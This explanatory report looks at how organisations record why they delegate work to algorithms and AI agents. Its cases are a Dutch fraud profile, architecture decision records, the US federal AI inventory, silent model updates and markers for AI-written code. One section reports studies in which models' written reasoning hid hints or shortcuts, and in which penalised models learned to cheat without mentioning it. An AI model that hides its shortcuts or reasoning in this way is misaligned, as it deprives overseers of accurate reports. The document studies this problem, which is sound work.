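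DUO had several chances to reconsider its reasons. In 2010 it was already known that staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, but nobody changed the model. In 2015 loans replaced the grant for new students in higher education, so the checks came to focus on vocational students. DUO considered revising the profile for this much narrower group but decided against it. Its yearly reports to the ministry mainly covered costs, money recovered and the share of grants it had reduced. After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the profile used ethnicity directly, found that it did not, and made no changes to it.

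The criteria themselves had been public since 2012. Algorithm Audit saw no sign that parliament, auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in them, but Amnesty International found at least two lawyers who had. When one raised it in 2020, DUO replied that its criteria were "objective". A field for the reason would not have forced anyone to find better grounds, but an entry reading "weights from a 2010 study, comparison group unknown; no comparison with random selection" would have given that lawyer something specific to challenge.

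### Who writes the reasons and who uses them

Engineers and planners had worked on this problem for decades before DUO built its profile. They use the term "design rationale" for the reasons behind a design, including the options its designers rejected. In 1970 Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed recording these reasons in an issue-based information system, or IBIS. An issue is a question to settle, a position is a possible answer, and arguments support or oppose each position. For the benefits office, the issue might be "Which advance requests should investigators examine?" and the positions might be a random sample, a checklist or a scoring tool. "Claimants can understand it" would be an argument for the checklist.

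Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built a graphical version, gIBIS, in the late 1980s. It displayed issues, positions and arguments as a network that several people could extend. Rejected positions stay in the network with the arguments against them, so a later reader can see what would have to change to justify choosing one of them instead.

Trials gave mixed results. Burgess Yakemovic and Conklin (1990), in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System*, describe a development team at the computer company NCR that kept its issues as indented text and found the method useful in its daily work. This suggests that such records can survive outside a laboratory. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, gave designers the recorded rationale of an earlier project. Many of the designers' questions were about reasons, but the documents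 answered only about two in five of these. The people who had kept the record had not foreseen what a newcomer would ask.

Jonathan Grudin, a researcher on group software, offered a reason why such systems so often fall out of use. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), he observed that the people who do the extra work for a shared system are often not those who benefit from it. His best-known example is the electronic calendar, which helps the manager who calls meetings but requires everyone else to keep their entries current. Design rationale is a hard case because the reader may not join the organisation until years later. The investigators of 2023 badly needed a record of the comparison group used for DUO's profile, but the officials who built the profile in 2010 would have gained almost nothing by writing one.

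An organisation can give people a reason to write the record by making approval depend on it, as Canada does when it requires an impact assessment before launch. But people who want a system approved have a motive to persuade, and they can resort to boilerplate, such as the template justifications in some US inventory entries. Asking for the best rejected alternative and the strongest evidence against the system makes a purely promotional answer harder to write.

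### Architecture decision records

Software teams have had some success with a much shorter format. *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), by the programmer Michael Nygard, proposes that teams write one or two pages about each decision that shapes a system's structure and store them with the code. Nygard was thinking of newcomers, who can only blindly accept or reverse a puzzling decision if they don't know the reasons for it. His format has five fields, filled in here for the benefits office's agent.

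| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A number and a short noun phrase | 7: AI agent for case preparation |
| Context | The facts and competing pressures, in neutral language | Caseworkers spend a third of their time collecting documents. Many files are incomplete. |
| Decision | The response, in full sentences that begin "We will" | We will let case agent 1.4 collect documents and draft case files. |
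| Status | Proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded | Accepted |
| Consequences | All the expected effects, including bad ones | Caseworkers gain time. They see fewer original documents and may miss what a draft leaves out. |

Teams never reuse a record's number or delete a reversed decision. They mark the old record as superseded and link it to its replacement, so a reader can follow how the decisions and their context changed. The consequences field helps a team decide whether to withdraw a delegation, because it records what the team expected. If the benefits office had accepted the risk that caseworkers would overlook gaps, a few overlooked gaps would be expected, but many would be a reason to reconsider.

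Nygard's format has no separate place for evidence or rejected options, and it doesn't require a review. A later template adds a list of options. *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, from the reference-management program JabRef, uses that template to record the decision to adopt it. The record lists five options, including no fixed format, and gives reasons for the choice.

Evidence on whether these records help comes mostly from people who chose to use them. Nygard reported that six to ten developers had joined projects with such records within a few months, and that all appreciated the context. Runde and Keeling describe an IBM team that turned to the format after a period of fast work when individuals made many decisions in isolation. Runde had spent his first two months there sifting through requirements and chasing colleagues to learn what the team could build.

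*Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found that use of architecture decision records on the code-hosting site GitHub was growing each year but still low. About half of the projects with any of these records had between one and five, which suggests that many teams tried the practice and stopped. Where it lasted, several people usually wrote the records. The study did not test whether the records helped anyone make better decisions.

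*Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends limiting each record to a single page and considering short decision records outside software too. The format would need additions for delegations, but its brevity is worth keeping because an official is more likely to write one page than to maintain a network of issues and arguments.

### An agent's account of its own reasons

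AI agents can write an explanation of every step with almost no effort, which seems to offer a way round Grudin's problem, but these explanations don't cover why someone delegated the work to them. The head of claims can explain why the office lets an agent prepare files, while the agent can only give an account of why it recommended refusing a particular claim. If someone asked the agent why the office had chosen it over a form-filling program, it would repeat whatever its instructions contained or produce a plausible guess, because it took no part in that decision.

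An agent's account of even its own actions is unreliable. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

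The hints were simple enough for a model to use without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to reason at length to exploit a hint, their written reasoning almost always revealed it. An agent's notes may therefore be a fair guide to a long calculation but a poor one to a quick bias, such as a reaction to a claimant's name. Notes on long calculations also become less reliable as models learn to do harder steps without writing them down.

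Training can make a model's stated reasons less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its stated reasons would have seen an improvement. Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had found a similar effect in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing about cheating and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

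An office that marks down an agent for giving awkward reasons could create the same incentive if its ratings feed into training. The office can still treat the agent's explanations as leads to test. Suppose the case agent recommends refusal and cites a missing payslip. A caseworker can add a payslip to a copy of the file and run the agent on it several times. If the agent keeps recommending refusal, the missing payslip was not the whole reason. The office can also ask for facts that a person can check, such as which documents the agent used and which rule it applied.

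If a caseworker makes the final decision, the file needs the caseworker's own reason. Labeling the agent's text, for example "written by case agent 1.4", would at least prevent confusion like that at the National Endowment for the Humanities, where the acting chairman did not know that ChatGPT had supplied the rationales. The office should also keep the instructions it gave the agent, as some software teams store prompts with their code. The instructions show what the office asked for, regardless of what the agent later writes about itself.

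### A model reason for the benefits office

The reason for the office's scoring tool could fit on a page. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Entry for risk-scoring model 3.2, 1 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Benefit hoped for | Find more fraud with the same investigators, who can examine 2 advance requests in 100. |
| Legal ground | The director's power to verify claims. Legal advice of 3 March 2025: a program may select requests for checking but may not refuse them. |
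| Evidence | In a trial in January 2025, investigators examined three groups of 200 requests without knowing how the office had selected them. They found fraud in 24 chosen by the tool, 15 chosen by a checklist and 8 chosen at random. |
| Weaknesses | The tool selected claimants under 25 at twice the rate of others. The office had no data on ethnicity and could not test for differences. |
| Alternatives rejected | Random selection: found a third as much fraud. Checklist of four rules: easier to explain, but found less. Examining every request: would need 50 times as many investigators. |
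| Conditions for withdrawal | The director returns to random selection if a yearly repeat of the trial finds less than 1.5 times as much fraud with the tool as at random, or if the legal advice changes. A change in who can claim advances requires a new trial before the tool continues. |
| Author and files | Signed by the director; trial run by the head of analysis. The office keeps the trial data until six years after it withdraws the tool. |

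Several of these entries address failures at DUO. The random group shows how much the tool adds, and the condition about who can claim would have required a new review in 2015. Tying the storage period to the end of the delegation keeps the analysis available while the tool is in use. The entry on ethnicity records that the office did not test for such differences, so that a later reader does not assume it tested and found none.

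Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the office to explain away a bad result, but the test is unreliable if the groups are too small. With 200 requests in each group, a tool that had become no better than chance would pass by luck more than 20% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it would pass about 3% of the time. Larger groups would require investigators to spend far more of their time on randomly chosen requests, so the director has to decide how much fraud the office is willing to miss during the trial to learn whether the tool still works.

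## Keeping entries accurate as systems and rules change

The benefits office's page of reasons describes its scoring tool as it stood on 1 April 2025. If staff overwrite the page whenever something changes, it will stay current, but nobody will be able to see what was true earlier. Suppose the office delays a claimant's payment in September 2026, replaces the model in October and receives a complaint about the delay in 2028. A register that shows only the current model would point the investigator to the wrong one. Agencies also rename, merge, split and retire systems, and governments rewrite the questions agencies must answer about them.

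The best evidence on this problem comes from the US federal AI inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets the questions and publishes the agencies' combined answers. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the earlier text.

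### Matching entries across three years

| Release | Entries | Fields | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Agency, number and year |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | None |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | Mostly agency and number; 704 entries had none |

The number of entries grew fivefold, but some of that growth may reflect federal agencies adding older systems rather than using more AI. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23.

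No identifier carried over from one release to the next, so Das and colleagues had to work out which entries described the same system. For 2024 and 2025, they first linked 1,162 pairs with matching titles. They then scored the remaining pairs within each agency on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and bureaus, with the title counting for 72% of the score. An algorithm proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and the first author checked 186 of them and accepted 170. The checks required fine distinctions. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" had a similar score to "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", but only the first pair described the same system.

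This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, 254 between 2023 and 2024, and 227 between 2023 and 2025. The researchers could follow only 150 uses through all three releases. About 62% of the 2024 entries have a known successor in 2025. The other 801 may describe systems that agencies dropped or that continued under a name too different to match. A permanent number on each entry would have shown which systems continued, without any need for matching.

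### Questions that came and went

OMB wrote new instructions for each release. Its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) followed a memorandum from the Biden administration, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) followed one from the Trump administration.

In 2024 OMB asked agencies whether certain systems could take a decision or action that significantly affected rights or safety without direct human involvement. More than 60% of the answers were "no". This question came closer than any other in the inventory to showing whether an agency had delegated a decision or was only using a tool, but OMB dropped it in 2025, so readers have answers for only one year. OMB also stopped asking how well agencies had documented their systems, after agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries in 2024.

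Some of the changes made the inventory more useful. OMB began asking whether agencies had trained the people who operate high-impact systems. It also brought back a question about AI techniques, which had been free-text in 2023 and absent in 2024, and gave agencies a fixed list of answers. The share of entries that named a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025, although the new options are less specific, so an agency that once wrote "convolutional neural network" now selects "computer vision".

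In 2024 each entry showed whether the use was one of 19 common tasks for commercial products, such as summarising a long report. In 2025 commercial AI moved to a separate file, where each agency gave one answer per task for the whole organisation. The share of agencies reporting that they used commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Part of that rise probably comes from the new format, since ticking a box takes less effort than writing an entry. In the new file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but OMB did not ask what data employees gave it or who checked the results. An agency would tick the same box whether employees used AI to summarise a newsletter or the evidence in a disputed claim.

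### Reclassified uses

How an agency classifies a system determines which questions the agency has to answer about it. In 2024 agencies marked each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. In 2025 OMB merged the first three into "high-impact", defined by the same kinds of effects, and added a category for uses "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". Agencies had to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses.

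Das and colleagues matched 272 uses classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 with their entries a year later. Agencies then classed 228 of them as high-impact, 16 as presumed high-impact but not high-impact, and 28 as not high-impact. Agencies no longer had to report on those safeguards for the 44 uses in the last two groups, about one in six. They had to justify moving a use to the second group but not to the third, and they gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses in the third.

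Some of these decisions may well have been right. In April 2026 the Department of Energy reclassified Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one laboratory as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. An office assistant might never be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But a reader who sees only the new label can't tell whether the department was correcting a mistake or trying to avoid paperwork.

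Requiring a reason does not ensure that it is useful. Of the 110 entries in the middle category, 109 had a justification, but these used only 69 distinct texts. The Department of Justice used one sentence, which restated OMB's definition, for all 32 of its entries. The other 77 justifications used 68 distinct texts, so most of the copying happened at the Department of Justice. Justifications that were not copied could also be uninformative, as when several Department of Energy entries stated that the impact "has not been determined".

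Two offices can also classify the same tool differently. PATTERN, which estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices may use the scores differently, which could justify different labels, but readers have no explanation to check.

Agencies can end the same duties by changing a system's status. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ICE moved a tool for capturing and analysing licence plates from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted its answers about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers and erased answers it had already completed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy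 & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that DHS keeps less documentation on a system when it decides the system is lower risk.

### Answers that agencies replaced

A full answer in one release could become a blank in the next, even when neither the question nor the classification had changed. For a fair comparison, Das and colleagues included only uses for which a question was required in both 2024 and 2025. They counted a blank that became an answer as a gain and the reverse as a loss.

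| Question | Uses compared | Gains | Gains at Justice | Losses | Losses at Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it use personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Across four such questions, the Department of Justice accounted for 89% of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 84% of the losses. For example, Justice left the question about personal information blank in every entry that required an answer in 2024 and answered it every time in 2025, while Veterans Affairs did nearly the reverse.

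These shifts make national trends hard to interpret. The share of entries reporting the use of personal information rose from 14.5% to 22.8%, but some of that rise may have occurred only because the Justice Department started answering the question. The Department of the Interior first recorded 52 matched uses as having a security authorisation, then recorded them as not having one. The department may have withdrawn the approvals, or somebody may have read the question differently, since an authorisation can apply to a larger system that contains the AI.

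Replacing an entry even once can remove information about a system, as happened with the Care Assessment Needs Score at Veterans Affairs. The 2024 entry listed diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and social history among the system's data, and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as inputs to the model. In 2025 the department left the questions about data and inputs blank, though nothing suggests that the system itself had changed.

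Some blanks were temporary. Das and colleagues used the files available in April 2026. FedScoop reported that Veterans Affairs posted a new version that month, which completed nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The department also moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them. But the nine fields cover matters such as testing and appeals, not the questions in the table above.

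### Hurricane Score

In February 2019, ICE began using an algorithm called Hurricane Score to estimate the risk that people in a monitoring programme for immigrants with pending cases would abscond. It scored each person from 1 to 5, with 5 being the highest risk. Officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

The table compares the account of the 2024 entry in the study with the 2025 entry, DHS's *Hurricane Score*.

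| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Demographic inputs | Included country of origin | Sex or gender, and age |
| Contesting a result | An established fallback and escalation process | No appeal, because of "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" |

DHS did not explain any of these changes. ICE may have retrained the model without country of origin, so that different models scored people before and after the change, or it may only have corrected the description of an unchanged model. A lawyer for someone whom ICE put under closer supervision in 2024 would need to know which happened, and a version number with a date would show it. The answer on appeals is also ambiguous, because DHS chose an option that combines three possible obstacles, only one of which is a legal bar.

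The 2025 entry described the score as "one of many factors", which Das and colleagues treat as a change in how DHS presented the tool. But the department's practice may not have changed. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) quotes an October 2024 letter in which DHS's chief AI officer wrote that the score was "used to inform human decision-making". The letter also named some inputs, including the number of violations and whether the person had a travel document.

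According to Mackler, the algorithm's inputs also included how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Closer supervision made a high score more likely, and a high score could then justify closer supervision. The 2025 entry mentions only "case management details and participant actions", which is too vague to reveal this.

In July 2026 DHS marked Hurricane Score as retired. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, could only guess why. She told FedScoop that the tool probably had not helped ICE as intended. The retirement is at least on record, but in the same update DHS deleted its entry for AskTSA without explanation. AskTSA had helped airport security staff sort public enquiries since December 2024, yet someone who sees only the new list would not know it had been there.

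### Other records of the same systems

Such gaps can be hard to fill from other official documents. Das and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Emma Lurie and four co-authors, *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, which compared the inventory with two older kinds of disclosure. Agencies publish system-of-records notices about the files they keep on individuals, and they submit information collection requests before asking the public to fill in forms. Lurie and colleagues also matched inventory entries from 2024 with those from 2025. They found it difficult to follow a system across the three sources or over time because the sources shared no permanent identifier and described systems at different levels of detail, and a yearly inventory can miss changes between releases.

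Germany has no federal register, but at least five federal and state initiatives have published information about AI systems. The same application sometimes appears on several platforms under different names. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) audited the two main platforms in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* and found that neither keeps earlier versions of its entries or publishes any duty to update them. Das and colleagues cite this finding to explain why researchers have rarely studied how registers change. In the United States, researchers could study these changes because OMB leaves the old files online.

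### Models that change under the same name

An entry can become wrong even if nobody at the organisation changes the system. Many offices use an AI model over the internet, through a supplier that can alter it at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves but that the supplier does not publicly disclose. The supplier might retrain the model, or change only its standing instructions, its safety filters or the rules that decide which model handles a request.

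Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, and five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one fixed version, called a snapshot. Only two published a central list showing which snapshot each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times, announcing at least one of the replacements in its change log. None of the companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the company was serving the same model covered by its safety evaluations. The study relied on public documents and standard access, so suppliers may tell large customers more.

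This matters for the benefits office because its delegation to case agent 1.4 ends on "any change of model or instructions". If the agent calls its model by a general name, the supplier could replace the model without anyone at the office noticing, and the agent would carry on preparing files after its authority had ended.

The office can reduce this risk by using a snapshot and writing its exact name in the record. Filters and other parts around the model can still change, so the office should also test the agent's behaviour. It could keep 200 closed cases and run the agent on them every month. If two runs on the same day normally disagree on about 4 recommendations, but this month's run disagrees with last month's on 30, something has probably changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change.

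### A versioned entry

A versioned entry keeps its old answers and adds each change as a new, dated version. Das and colleagues recommend giving every entry a permanent identifier, with links when systems merge, split or change names. They would also keep retired entries visible and publish a log of changes to the questions. For each reclassification, the agency would give the old and new categories, the office responsible and the evidence. It would also state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed, which it could not do by copying out OMB's definition.

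Each change to an entry needs two dates, one for when it took effect and one for when somebody recorded it. A German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used for their audit calls for "bitemporal" records, the database term for records that keep both dates. For example, an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews has a start date of June 2025, but DHS listed it as not yet deployed until the July 2026 update. If DHS had corrected the status and start date without recording when it did so, a later reader would assume that the public had known about the tool from the beginning.

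A versioned entry needs more codes for missing answers than "none", "unknown" and "not applicable", because questions and duties change between releases. Das and colleagues sorted the inventory's answers into six kinds, including "unknown" and "withheld", and recommend that public files also mark pending updates and duties that have ended. A register could use these codes:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
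|---|---|---|
| Not asked | That year's form had no such question | Whether a system could act without human involvement, in 2025 |
| Not required | The entry's category or status exempted it | Safeguards for a tool that went back to a pilot |
| Pending | The agency owes an answer by a stated date | Risk-management fields before the April 2026 deadline |
| Unknown | The agency tried to find out and could not | A supplier will not disclose its training data |
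| Withheld | A named law or security reason prevents publication | Certain fields in some Department of Labor entries |
| None | The agency checked, and there is nothing to report | No way to appeal |

All this takes work, and agencies already leave many fields blank. A register can limit the burden by requiring a new layer only when the system's version, limits, owner, status or risk category changes, not for spelling corrections. A permanent log may also make agencies reluctant to correct errors in public. Critics faulted several of DHS's July edits, although some also gave the department credit for updating the inventory before the next yearly release.

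Here is how the imaginary benefits office might record the replacement of its scoring model. Replacing the model ended the first delegation, so the director had to sign a new one.

| Part | Entry BO-0017, fraud triage, version 2 |
|---|---|
| In force from | 1 October 2026 |
| Recorded on | 5 October 2026 |
| What changed | Risk-scoring model 3.3 replaced model 3.2. The cut-off score stays at 0.80. |
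| Type of change | System; the rules and the form did not change |
| Authority | New delegation signed by the director on 28 September 2026, valid until 30 September 2027 |
| Reason | In a trial with 1,000 requests per group, investigators found fraud in 130 chosen by model 3.3, 95 chosen by model 3.2 and 40 chosen at random. |
| Risk category | High-risk before and after; head of analysis reviewed it on 21 September 2026 |
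| Missing answers | Differences by ethnicity: unknown, because the office has no data |
| Earlier version | Version 1, in force from 1 April 2025 to 30 September 2026, remains visible |

The investigator who receives the 2028 complaint can look up the day in September 2026 when the office held the payment and see that model 3.2 was in use. If another claimant had phoned on 2 October to ask which model scored a request made that morning, staff would have checked the register and wrongly answered "3.2". The second date, the recording date, shows that the register still listed 3.2 when they answered.

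## Recording which software was written by AI

The benefits office's register can show that model 3.3 replaced model 3.2 on 1 October 2026, but not who wrote the code in either version. Programmers keep that information in a version-control system, which stores every earlier state of a project's files. Most use Git, which Linus Torvalds created in 2005 for work on the core of the Linux operating system. Git has no field for recording which code a developer delegated to an AI agent, so programmers and toolmakers have tried several ways of adding one.

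### What Git records

In Git, a developer saves a set of changes as a commit. Each commit holds a snapshot of the files, a link to the previous commit, a message, and the names of the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the project, each with a time. Git calculates the commit's identifier from all of this, so altering an old message changes the identifier of that commit and every later one. The command "git blame" shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

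The two names often differ in the Linux kernel, where developers email their changes to a maintainer who decides what to accept. For example, Sasha Levin's commit *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, which added the kernel's first rules on AI, has sign-offs from Levin and one other person.

The author and committer names in a Git commit are text from a developer's settings, and Git does not check them. Developers can also sign commits cryptographically, but a signature only shows that someone had access to a key. An agent running on a developer's laptop normally commits under her name and may be able to use her key. If she commits an agent's code unread, Git records the same information as if she had typed every line. The record identifies a person to ask about the code, but it doesn't show whether she understood it. Some agents have their own accounts, and the author field then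 names the agent instead of the person who gave it the task.

### Markers in commit messages

The simplest way to mark AI work is a trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message. GitHub shows anyone named in a "Co-authored-by" trailer as an additional author. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds "Co-Authored-By: Claude" with an Anthropic email address.

Whether a trailer appears, and what it says, depends on the tool's settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace the trailer's text with their own, and that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets them turn its trailer off. It also reports that Microsoft's editor VS Code changed its default for crediting Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, in three consecutive releases.

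A trailer can also be false. A project on the code site of 3GPP, a telecoms standards body, had to remove a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" line that VS Code had added because of a bug (3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*). Because a commit's identifier depends on its message, correcting such a line means rewriting the project's history from that commit onwards.

### The Linux kernel's rules

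The Linux kernel has long required a "Signed-off-by" line. The person named in it certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign off and take full responsibility.

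The first version of these rules came out with Linux 7.0 in 2026 and also asked contributors to disclose AI help, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes. The documentation gave this example of the trailer, which names a tool, a model and two code checkers:

> Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse

In July, Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed replacing the tool and model names with "LLM" (large language model). Brauner, a kernel developer, thought the names gave companies free advertising and readers little useful information. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, posted the patch for comment because he doubted there was a consensus. He noted that at least one maintainer already deleted the trailers before accepting patches.

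Another developer, Jeff Layton, argued in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* for dropping the requirement altogether, because not everyone followed it and nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information. One reply said that maintainers could not enforce the rule, since a contributor could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise. Another participant asked how much help should count. A developer might have a model write a whole patch in one attempt, or might also review every line afterward.

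By mid-October the maintainers had decided to drop the trailer. According to a report from the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they still want to know how a developer made a patch, and participants in the discussion suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is less precise and presents the decision as the end of disclosure. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, also requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids trailers that credit a model, according to a message in the kernel debate.

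A cover letter reaches the reviewer when the information is most useful. But it does not become part of the Git history, so someone tracing a fault five years later would have to find the original email.

### Line-level records and stored sessions

A trailer covers a whole commit, even if the agent wrote only 20 of its 300 lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format published in January, records AI work by line. Its sample record attributes lines 42 to 67 of parser.ts to Claude Opus 4.5 and links to the conversation that produced them. The format can label contributors as human, AI, mixed or unknown.

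To find out who wrote a line, a reader uses "git blame" to find the commit that last changed it, then looks in that commit's Agent Trace record for a range containing the line. The record can also hold a hash of the lines, a short code calculated from their content, which helps tools recognise the lines after someone moves them.

The format leaves toolmakers to decide where to store the records and what to do when developers combine or reorder commits. It also makes the model's name and the link to the conversation optional, so a valid record can contain little more than a file name and a range of lines.

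*agent-trace CLI*, a working tool based on the format, shares its records through Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing its identifier. Git does not copy notes by default when someone downloads a project, so a new developer could receive the code without the records about AI.

Other tools keep the whole session, including the developer's instructions and the agent's replies. Git AI stores authorship in Git notes with pointers to transcripts. Its version for individuals keeps the transcripts on the developer's computer, while teams can use a shared store that removes passwords and personal data. Another tool, Entire, indexes sessions alongside commits, according to the blog post *git bla(i)me*.

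A session transcript shows what the developer asked for, which is the closest thing to a reason in these records. If a programmer at the benefits office told an agent to skip the fraud check for advances under £50, the transcript would preserve that instruction. It might not include the office's reason, which belongs in something like an architecture decision record. A transcript kept only on the programmer's laptop may also be lost when they leave.

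### Build provenance step by step

Computers usually run a packaged program that a build service has produced from the source code. An attacker or a mistake could put something into the package that is not in the source. Build provenance links the package to the source code it was built from.

Many build services use in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how people make software. An in-toto attestation has three main parts:

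- The subject lists the files that the statement is about, with a hash of each.
- The predicate contains the claim itself, and a label identifies what kind of claim it is. For a build, it names the source and its commit, the build settings and the service that ran the build. It can also list other software that went into the package.
- An envelope around both carries one or more signatures.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets requirements for producing this provenance. Its build levels guard against different problems.

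| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

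Suppose the benefits office receives a new package of its scoring tool. Its software can check the provenance in four steps:

1. Use the build service's public key to check the signature. This fails if anyone has changed the statement since the service signed it.
2. Calculate the package's hash and compare it with the one in the statement, to make sure that the statement is about this package.
3. Check that the signer is a build service the office trusts at the level it requires.
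4. Compare the source, commit and settings with those the office approved.

The last step works only if the office recorded what it approved. A validly signed package built from an unapproved commit would pass the first three steps.

SLSA also has levels for source code. The highest requires two trusted people to agree to each change, and the person who submits the change can be one of them. If an agent wrote the code under that person's account, the other reviewer may be the only human who read it, or nobody may have read it.

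A software bill of materials lists a product's components, with details such as versions, suppliers and licences. An organisation can use these lists to find which of its products are affected by a newly discovered security flaw in a common library. An AI bill of materials adds models and the datasets used to develop them. For the benefits office, it would list risk-scoring model 3.3 and its training data, but not a coding agent that helped write the program that uses the model, because the agent is not a component.

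| Record | Authorship | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | The name in someone's settings | No evidence | Whatever the message gives |
| AI trailer | A person or tool reported AI help | No evidence | None |
| Human sign-off | A named person took responsibility | A promise, in the kernel's case | None |
| Agent Trace record | The lines a tool attributed to a model | No evidence | Possibly in the linked conversation |
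| Stored session | What the person asked for and the agent wrote | Sometimes visible in follow-up questions | The request, but often not the motive |
| Build provenance | The source and service behind a package | No evidence | None |
| SLSA's highest source level | The accounts that proposed and approved a change | Two people agreed, but may not have read it | None |
| Bill of materials | Suppliers of components | No evidence | None |

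### How much public code carries a marker

By mid-October 2025, between 15% and 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). In *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined a later sample of new projects. They found adoption more than twice as high as in their earlier study and strong signs that they had missed some of it.

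The share of individual commits is much smaller. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories, which hold projects' files and history. Among projects with at least one marked commit, AI-marked commits rose from 1.6% of the total in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, not counting ordinary bots. Horikawa and colleagues studied 1,226 established, active repositories and found markers from five agents on about 6% of commits between June 2025 and August 2026. Claude Code's share of the commits they tested month by month grew from 0.3% to 10.8%.

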